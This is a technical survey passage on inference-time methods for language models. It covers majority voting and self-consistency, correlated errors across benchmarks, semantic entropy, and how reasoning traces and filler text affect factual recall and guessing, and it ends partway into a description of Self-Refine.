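The most common sampled answer can differ from the greedy answer. Suppose the most probable line of reasoning has probability 0.2 and leads to the answer 12, while ten other lines, each with probability 0.05, all lead to 15. Greedy decoding may well follow the single most probable line and return 12. Voting returns 15, which has a total probability of 0.5. Voting therefore favours the right answer when a problem has many valid solutions but different mistakes lead to different answers.

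Voting sharpens the model's answer distribution, so the most probable answer is returned more often than it would be from a single sample. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote over 25 samples returns the first about 85% of the time. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on each token, whereas voting acts on final answers, counting together all the lines of reasoning that reach the same answer.

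Sharpening only reweights the answers a model already samples, using only their frequency. It therefore corrects a wrong answer only when the right one is already the model's most common answer.

The right answer can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. Over 40 samples, such a model gives the right answer about 12 times. If its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets about 3 votes. If a single wrong answer instead attracts 40% of the samples, it gets about 16 votes and wins. Accuracy therefore rises steadily with the number of samples only on questions where the right answer is the model's most likely answer, though the book states the claim without this condition.

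### Condorcet's theorem

The classical argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose $N$ voters, with $N$ odd, choose between two options, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$P_N=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

As voters are added, $P_N$ approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below one half. With 25 voters, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and about 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

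It is hard to tell from a language model's average accuracy which of these cases applies, because $p$ varies from question to question. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly in 95% of samples and the other 40% correctly in only 5% of samples has an average accuracy of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. Voting over 25 samples raises its accuracy to almost 100% on the first group and lowers it to almost zero on the second, so its average becomes about 60%. A model with a 59% chance of answering each question correctly would instead rise to about 82%.

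The program draws each sample without regard to the others, so the samples for any one question are independent. Across questions, however, their errors are correlated. In the example, two samples for a randomly chosen question are both wrong 36% of the time, compared with 17% if errors were independent across the whole test. Most discussions of correlated errors in voting refer to this clustering of errors on particular questions.

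In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy across all the questions rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

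Both results are possible because the losses are mostly small and the gains can be large. If a model picks the right option on a question 15% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by 15 points. If it picks the right option 35% of the time and splits its other answers evenly among three wrong options, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 65 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while the gains on a few questions were as high as 66 or 70.

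If we knew in advance how many votes to use on each question, accuracy would reach 48.6% and 44.0%. Bahuguna found no way to do this with little compute. He tried accepting the winner of an eight-sample vote when at least three quarters of the samples agreed, and taking all 64 votes otherwise. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of the result from always using 64 votes. This is unsurprising, because the rule returns the most common answer among the samples either way.

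### *Consensus is Not Verification*

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether voting improves truthfulness. It used five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and yes-or-no questions from four benchmarks. BoolQ contains factual questions, Com2Sense covers whether everyday scenarios make sense, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. Predict-the-Future, which the team wrote, covers events after the models' training data ended. Each benchmark supplied 100 questions except Humanity's Last Exam, which had only 35 with yes-or-no answers.

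For each question and model, they drew 25 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. They also asked the models how confident they were and what share of language models would answer yes. They then compared five rules for choosing the final answer:

- the majority vote;
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular each response predicted its answer would be;
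- the Surprisingly Popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the correct answer when the majority is wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to say the same. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% yes. Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it.

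The rule works only if a minority both knows the truth and anticipates the common mistake. Samples from one model are unlikely to include such a minority because they all come from the same weights. A sample that happens to be correct contains no private information about how the others will answer.

None of the five rules gave a consistent gain. The table compares the average accuracy of a single sample with that of a majority vote at temperature 1.0.

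| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 27.3 → 28.7 | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

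Voting raised accuracy in 8 of the 19 cases, lowered it in 10 and left it unchanged in one. Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, did not produce a rule that worked across benchmarks either. Choosing the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, but no better than chance on the other benchmarks.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to correlated errors. As evidence, they report that the models predicted other models' votes much more accurately than their confidence predicted whether their own answers were correct. Rules based on confidence or predicted popularity therefore tended to follow the consensus rather than the truth.

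They also gave the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice is correct, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this. The cause could be fairly trivial. For instance, two models might both tend to pick a letter that appears in the string. The result therefore does not show how much of the models' agreement on real questions has the same cause.

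Finally, they compared the most common answer at the two temperatures and found that it changed in only 2.9% of 1,575 question–model pairs, so raising the temperature within this range rarely changes the outcome of a vote. They take this as evidence that a higher temperature adds little real diversity, but the evidence is weak, because the most common of 25 answers can stay the same even when the individual answers vary a great deal.

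*Consensus is Not Verification* seems to have appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The conference's summary describes the same question, kinds of task and conclusion. Jessica Chudnovsky, a co-author of the original paper, announced the conference paper as "our" work in a post that the Stanford AI Lab (2026) shared.

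### How far the negative result extends

Each benchmark is limited in what it can show. On Predict-the-Future, single answers were already at chance, between 49% and 53%. No rule for combining answers can supply useful information that the model lacks, so this failure doesn't show how such rules would perform on questions the model knows something about.

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had failed. For yes-or-no questions, this selects cases where the answer models favour is wrong. That probably explains why accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing, and why the popular answer was so often false. The result is still evidence of shared errors, because models that weren't used to select the questions made the same mistakes. But it can't show how often consensus is wrong on questions that weren't selected because models failed them.

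On Com2Sense, the votes were wrong more often than the single-answer error rates can account for. With 25 votes between two options, voting can multiply the chance of a wrong answer by at most about 1.45, which happens when the model answers a question correctly about 35% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's single answers were wrong 35% of the time, so a vote over such answers should be wrong at most about 51% of the time, but the reported figure is 59%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the limit is about 54% and the reported figure is 61%. Some other difference between the single answers and the votes must have contributed, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do not explain it.

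On BoolQ, the remaining benchmark, voting raised one model's score by 5.9 points and another's by 2.2, and changed the rest by no more than 0.1. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is eight to ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The prompt also limited answers to "just YES or NO", whereas self-consistency was designed for answers that follow written reasoning.

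Other experiments have found that voting improves accuracy on factual questions even without a way to check the answers. Oh and Lee compared a single answer with a vote over ten, using up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, voting raised Llama-3.1-8B from 62.4% to 72.7%, Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 56.1% and Llama-3.3-70B from 85.2% to 86.3%. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the same models gained 5.8, 2.6 and 1.1 points. TruthfulQA's questions are written to invite misconceptions, but on some of them the model's most common answer is true when a single response is wrong.

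The size of these gains depends on the baseline. Oh and Lee sampled their candidates at a temperature of 0.9, and if they produced the single answers in the same way, part of the gain comes from removing noise that sampling added. In *Inside-Out*, where the baseline was greedy decoding, returning the most frequent answer among 1,000 samples raised accuracy on hard factual questions by less than one point. Voting probably improves factual accuracy a little on average, and more for small models than for large ones.

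### Why voting works in mathematics

Self-consistency, a plain vote among sampled answers, improves accuracy in mathematics without an external verifier. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), voting over 16 samples raised Qwen2.5-3B from 55.7% to 69.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, the gain was 10.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family and 3.3 for the 7-billion one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that combining answers succeeds in mathematics because an external verifier, such as a proof checker, can filter out the wrong ones. That explanation applies to methods that submit many candidates to a checker, but not to self-consistency.

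A better explanation is that wrong answers in mathematics are more scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

$$C=\sum_{a}\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that gave the wrong answer $a$. If a model gives five wrong answers and only three of them match, $C$ is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

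With reasoning mode off, two Qwen3 models had an index between 0.10 and 0.38 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems. The index was higher, between 0.59 and 0.65, on two multiple-choice benchmarks that cover science and other subjects. One of these benchmarks offers ten options per question, so the models could have spread their errors over many wrong answers, but they mostly did not.

On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer is the same, so the index is always 1. The right answer needs more than half of the votes to win, while in open-ended mathematics it may need less than a third. For accuracy, binary questions therefore seem closer to the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

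Some errors in mathematics do concentrate on one answer, so scattering is only a partial explanation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples on each of 128 MATH problems and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65 to 87% of all the wrong responses. But such problems were only 4 to 26% of the total, depending on the model. Concentration is also to be expected on these problems, because a wrong answer usually needs many samples to win a vote.

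### Errors that repeat in every sample

Voting cannot correct errors that a model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues studied nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found these errors about as common in large models as in small ones. Other errors become much rarer with size, so the repeated ones make up a growing share of the total. If this pattern continues in newer models, voting should help less as models improve. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature would have made some of the repeated errors vary between samples.

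The same errors defeat semantic entropy, a popular way of detecting unreliable answers that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023. It measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A program draws several answers, often ten, and groups them with the help of a smaller language model. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If group $c$ has a share $p(c)$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

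$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

Ten answers that split by meaning into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03, using natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero even if they are all wrong, so the detector gives a repeated error the lowest possible uncertainty score.

This detector did little better than guessing, or worse, when Tan and colleagues tested it on repeated errors. That result follows almost directly from how they selected the errors, because all fifteen samples had to agree with the greedy answer. The right answers did not have to meet this condition, so some of them varied across samples and looked less reliable than the errors.

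Methods that don't count samples also did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the average probability of the tokens scored 0.82 on varying errors and 0.63 on repeated ones, and the model's judgment of its own answer scored 0.76 and 0.63. A probe trained on labelled answers from the same dataset scored 0.92 and 0.79.

Adding votes from a different model may help if its errors are different. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found much more overlap in mathematics, where models that got the same MATH problem wrong gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the second excludes questions that only one model got wrong. A second model is most useful when it is right where the first is wrong, which the 9.6%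 figure suggests may be fairly common. However, a vote between them still needs a way to decide which model to trust when they disagree.

A prompt can also cause errors to repeat. Models tend to overlook information in certain parts of a long text. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2026) tested whether voting corrects this, using eight models, including GPT-4o, on questions and summarising tasks based on texts that averaged 3,600 to 18,400 words. Choosing among eight samples gave a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of 56 combinations of model and task.

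On most of these tasks the answers were free-form, so GPT-4o picked the best one and there was no vote. Only one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, used a majority vote, so it gives cleaner evidence. None of the eight models improved significantly on it, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4 and 8 points.

Byerly and Khashabi then gave smaller models up to 30 documents and varied the position of the one that contained the answer. On the task of naming that document, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases when it came last of 30. In one example, seven of the eight samples took their answer from the first document. The model has the same bias each time it processes the text, so further sampling mostly repeats the mistake.

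### Voting with reasoning models and frontier models

Newer models usually reason at length before answering. Althoubi studied how this affects voting by switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which kept the weights the same. He drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by 12 to 15 percentage points. The effect also appeared on questions that both modes often got wrong, in all nine comparisons that had enough data, so a difference in which questions the models got wrong doesn't fully explain it.

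By itself, this should make voting less effective. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so the pattern of errors mattered on fewer questions. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, across the eight models in the study, voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not a model reasoned. The reasoning models gained fewer points (1.1, against 3.5 without reasoning) only because they made fewer errors to begin with.

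Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote by a statistically reliable margin. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Bahuguna offers a possible explanation. Across all questions pooled, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence at the moment of stating its answer was somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But among samples for the same question, which are the ones a vote has to choose between, there was no detectable difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

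Strong agreement is an unreliable sign of truth even in much larger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs of 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025). On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed in 77% of the runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs. The mid-sized model gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, regardless of their content.

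*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined the same family and found that the model's tendency to favour one answer to each question could explain 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA. This explanation does not require the samples to influence each other or share a more complicated bias. Likewise, in the Condorcet example, the draws are independent but the most likely answer to many questions is wrong.

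Voting can correct few errors on tests that the strongest models nearly master. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that GPT-5, with a single sample per question, correctly answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, leaving about a dozen errors. Ku found that sampling several responses had no meaningful effect across eight reasoning models.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports much larger changes on 100 GSM8K problems. With five samples, GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. The starting scores are implausibly low, since the far smaller Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% on GSM8K in Oh and Lee's tests. Some errors probably came from how the experiment prompted the models or extracted their answers. If so, the changes are weak evidence about the effect of voting.

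## Reasoning before answering

Voting chooses among answers a model has already produced, whereas having the model write out its reasoning first changes the answers themselves. This clearly helps with arithmetic, where each written step makes the next one easier, but it is less clear why it should help a model recall a fact, such as who wrote a book.

### Prompted and trained reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022, the user asks the model to think step by step or shows it worked examples. Reasoning models do this without being asked because their developers train them with reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains of reasoning, and training makes those that end in a right answer more likely. Researchers call the written reasoning a trace.

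A model that answers immediately has to choose the first token of its answer in a single run of the network over the question. If it writes a reasoning trace first, the network runs again for every token of the trace, and each run can use what the earlier ones produced. To multiply 1241 by 123, for example, the model can write down the partial products 124,100, 24,820 and 3,723 and then add them.

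A question about who someone married has no such intermediate results. By the data-processing inequality, reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from the model's weights. If reasoning helps with such questions, it must either help the model find a fact it has stored or raise the probability of an answer that was already likely.

### Switching reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall* was designed to tell these two possibilities apart. Gekhman and colleagues ran three hybrid models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of short factual questions, about 90% of which can be answered in a single step. They also asked 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, covering the same four relations as *Inside-Out*.

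They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and computed pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ tries. If $c$ of the 100 samples are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{100-c}{k}\Big/\binom{100}{k}$$

A question with one right answer among 100 samples scores 0.01 at $k=1$ and 1 at $k=100$, so the score at large $k$ shows whether the model can reach the right answer at all.

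In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. In mathematics and programming, researchers have usually compared a base model with a version trained to reason, and found gains at small $k$ but not at large $k$, which suggests that training mostly made the model give answers it could already reach more often. The gains at large $k$ in *Thinking to Recall* suggest surfacing, because they come from questions that the model rarely or never answered correctly without reasoning.

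To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative gains over all values of $k$, giving large $k$ more weight:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100}k\,g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100}k},\qquad g_k=\frac{P_k}{Q_k}-1$$

Here $P_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on and $Q_k$ is pass@k with it off. By this measure, weaker models gained more than stronger ones, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge. But part of this pattern comes from the formula, because a ten-point rise counts as 50% from a base of 20 and only 17% from a base of 60.

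Questions that the dataset labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning did not benefit detectably more from reasoning than simple ones did. There were few such questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, if reasoning helped mainly by breaking questions into parts, these questions should have benefited noticeably more.

### Knowledge or varied guesses?

Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. If a model gives the same wrong answer 100 times without reasoning but makes 100 different guesses with reasoning, one of those guesses may be right by chance, even though the model hasn't recalled anything.

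Calderon and colleagues found on WikiProfile that when models trained for reasoning were allowed to think, a larger share of their responses to the same question was right. If thinking only made the models' guesses more varied, accuracy on a single try would barely change, and the answers to each question would become less consistent. They also count a model as knowing a fact only if most of its responses to each of four questions are right, which is hard to achieve by guessing. And thinking helped far more often with facts the model had stored than with facts it had not, whereas varied guessing should help with both.

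Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it improved recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least visited Wikipedia articles and by 11.3 points for the most visited. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on questions that reversed the order of the source text and 12 points on those that kept it.

This evidence makes varied guessing unlikely as the main explanation, but guessing could still account for some of the questions that became reachable only at $k=100$. Some SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a year, and a hundred guesses at a year will often include the right one. This is less of a problem for EntityQuestions, because the names of spouses and record labels are hard to guess.

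### Filler text in place of reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues then tested what in the reasoning improves accuracy, using Gemini-2.5-Flash. They replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single try was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

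The filler contains no information about the answer, so the improvement has to come from the weights. Extra computation probably explains it, since the network runs again for every token, even a meaningless one. But the model might instead perform better in reasoning mode, perhaps because its developers trained it more there. To check, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in the same mode. The longer filler did better, so length matters too.

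One example question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although the trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. Repeated filler also led to 2018, while the single phrase led to a wrong answer. The years 2018 and 2019 are adjacent, so luck could have played a part.

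On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k improved as the filler grew to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning across the range of $k$.

### Recalling related facts

The content of the trace must therefore also matter. The traces rarely contained derivations, but they often listed facts related to the question. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra.

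Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. To test the idea, they had another model extract the facts from each trace and remove any that restated the question or gave away its answer. In the example, the list kept the first nine kings but not the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When they gave this list to the original model with reasoning switched off, the model again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

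On both datasets, the lists of facts clearly beat filler of the same length and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. When the list replaced the reasoning trace in reasoning mode, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full reasoning, using far less text.

A list could still mention the right answer in another context, which might be enough to prompt the model to give it. The researchers therefore also tried removing every fact that mentioned the right answer. The gain shrank but remained well above the gain from filler, so these mentions explain only part of it. Since the model wrote all the facts itself, this is fairly direct evidence of surfacing, in which recalling one stored fact helps the model recall another.

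### When the recalled facts are false

False facts that a model recalls while reasoning may also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact with a separate call to Gemini-2.5-Flash, this time with web search. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces and 26.4% of hallucinated ones ended in a correct answer. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

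Much of this difference could come from hard questions, which lead to both false facts and false answers. The researchers compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question and fitted a line relating the two success rates. Its slope was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. They took this to mean that false facts still have an effect after controlling for difficulty. But sampling noise in the clean traces' success rates also flattens such a line, and some questions had as few as ten traces of one kind. The comparison supports a weaker link between false facts and false answers than the raw percentages suggest. Inserting false facts into clean traces and checking whether the answers change would be a firmer test.

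Finally, they calculated how accurate the model would be if a system kept only certain traces. The table gives the model's accuracy on a single try.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

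The last three rows exclude 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, so small differences from the first two rows mean little. Even so, filler seems to provide most of the gain on a single try. The content of the reasoning matters more at larger $k$, where it helps the model produce rarer answers.

Keeping only the reasoning traces with correct facts adds about three points over full reasoning. Part of that gain comes from outside the model, because the checker used web search. Keeping all traces that state facts, true or false, needs no search and adds 2.3 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.5 on EntityQuestions.

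### Facts a model could work out

Some answers follow from what a model has learned even though no training document states them. If a model has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it could work out that dogs are warm-blooded. Models do this well when the facts are in the prompt but often fail when the facts are only in the weights. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) studied whether reasoning can close this gap.

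Researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about invented categories with made-up names, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them. They then taught it to reason about these facts, using a few example traces written by a stronger model and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to 974 questions. They also trained it on documents about a second invented system of categories, but gave it no practice in reasoning about that system.

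On questions that required combining two learned facts, the reasoning model did about as well as a model that had all the documents in its prompt. It did nearly as well on the second system. The main alternative, adding inferred statements to the training data, helped only on the first system, for which the researchers had generated such statements.

Pure reversals remained difficult. An example is asking which animals are mammals when the documents say only that dogs are mammals and no chain of other facts leads to the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues studied such questions further with invented celebrities. The model learned descriptions from names, then had to give the name from a description. Without reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts per question. Reasoning brought some success, but the model's single-attempt accuracy stayed low, well below that of a model with the documents in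 its prompt.

In the successful traces, the model searched through names instead of reversing the fact directly. When asked who was the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through the names it remembered one by one. It recalled the description that went with each name, such as architect or hoverboard racer, and rejected the name if the description did not match. Every step went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. The weights already held the information, and the search made it usable but required more computation.

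Generating names and then verifying them works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls its description correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues had to train the model to produce random names from the dataset, so that every name had some chance of appearing, and they found the model's checks unreliable. The dataset had only 120 names, and going through everyone a model has read about would be impractical without some clue to narrow the search.

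Their result may differ from Calderon and colleagues' because the two studies used different kinds of fact. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking nearly removed GPT-5's difficulty with reversed questions, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2, but they tested facts from Wikipedia. Such facts usually appear elsewhere on the web too, often in the other order, and related facts can serve as clues. The facts about invented celebrities had neither advantage.

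### Longer reasoning and guessing

Making a model reason for longer is a different change from switching reasoning on. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions at several reasoning lengths. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as long with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. The lowest limits had often cut their reasoning short. This fits the results with filler, where the benefit also levelled off.

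Longer reasoning often increased false answers. On SimpleQA, their share of all questions rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less, even though the prompt told it to answer only when sure. The model attempted more questions without knowing more answers. In a few models, false answers decreased. Their share fell by over 12 points for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mostly because it declined more often.

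Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest how this happens. In one, the model wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" of the year and gave it as the answer, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through short traces but 17.2% of the way through long ones. This does not show that the model settled on it sooner in long traces, because 17.2% of the way through a trace eight times as long is a later point, counted in tokens.

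Current models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from a firm that tests AI models independently. Its hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%.

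According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), in November GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so on 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra was also second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, so a model can know a great deal and still usually guess when it doesn't know the answer.

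These figures compare models and do not isolate the effect of reasoning effort. Models can differ greatly even at the same setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while Astra's accuracy was four points higher. The length of reasoning also varies between models at the same setting, since GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks.

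In the benchmark's one comparison of the same model at different effort levels, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up, on an index that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. The extra effort did not raise the score, but the index combines accuracy and guessing, so we cannot tell from it whether either changed. The best evidence that longer reasoning itself leads to more guessing still comes from Zhao and colleagues' tests of older models. Developers seem able to change this tendency considerably through training.

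### Where the method ends and training begins

Asking a model to think step by step and switching its reasoning on are both inference-time methods, because neither changes the model's weights. But how much they help depends on how the model was trained. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from filler text, and that later researchers had to train models to use it. Gemini-2.5-Flash benefited without being trained specifically on filler, probably because learning to reason had taught it to use the extra computation.

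A prompt to reason adds little when a model already reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that "think step-by-step" improved recall by 0.8% on average across four models and two datasets. Forcing the models to leave their reasoning empty made their recall 6.9% worse. Ma and Hewitt concluded that training on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason about facts as well as they could, and then trained one with rewards for correct trivia answers.

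Such training uses imported labels, since someone has to supply the right answers, but the labels need not contain the facts in the test. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, practice on one invented system of categories improved the model's answers about a second system that had no labels. The model learned from the labels how to search its memory, much as a probe learns from labelled examples how to read activations.

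This also affects the choice of baseline. A hybrid model with reasoning switched off may do worse than a model trained from the start to answer directly, so the difference between its two modes may overstate what reasoning adds. Most users of a reasoning model already get answers written after a reasoning trace. If those answers are the baseline, switching reasoning on adds nothing, and an inference-time method has to improve on them in some other way, such as choosing better traces or correcting them.

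## Checking and revising one's own answer

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Most people would need many attempts to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do. If a language model is also better at checking answers than at producing them, it could catch and correct errors in its own finished answers. *Inside-Out* gave some evidence of this in small models. Asking a model whether a proposed answer was right separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's probability of generating each answer did.

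A self-check is a model's judgment of its own answer. In self-refinement, the model also criticises the answer and writes a new one, without feedback from people, tools or other models.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model with three prompts:

1. The model writes an answer $y_0$ to the input $x$.
2. It reads the input and its latest answer $y_t$, and writes feedback $f_t$.
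3. It reads the input and all its earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new answer $y_{t+1}$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that no change is needed, or for at most four rounds.

The prompts include examples of feedback that names a specific fault and a remedy. In one case the model had written a program that added the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula $N(N+1)/2$ would be better, and the model then rewrote the program to use the formula.

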